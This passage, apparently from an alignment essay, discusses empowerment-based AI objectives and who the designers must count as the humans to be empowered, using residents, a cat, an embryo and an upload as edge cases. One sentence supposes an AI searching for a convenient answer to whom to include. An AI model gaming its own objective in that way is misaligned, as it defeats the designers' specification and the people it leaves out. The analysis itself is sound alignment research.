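Cannell claimed that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". The part about values still holds. Once designers have specified who "us" refers to, the AI can help those people without knowing what each of them wants, as the experiments with known beneficiaries showed on a small scale. But the principle doesn't determine whom to include. Every remedy that closes one of the routes either takes that answer from outside the principle or leaves the AI too weak to search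 for a convenient one.

Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that only the parts of their world model describing people's habits and expectations of each other depend significantly on meaning. This holds only because someone else supplies the set of humans. An AI that had to draw up the set itself would also need to know what a human is.

Deciding who counts is still a smaller task than learning the values of eight billion people. Nearly everyone would agree that the forty residents count, but there would be more disagreement about the home's cat, a frozen embryo at the clinic that treated the couple, or an upload of a resident who died last year. The designers would have to settle each case before the AI could add up its score.
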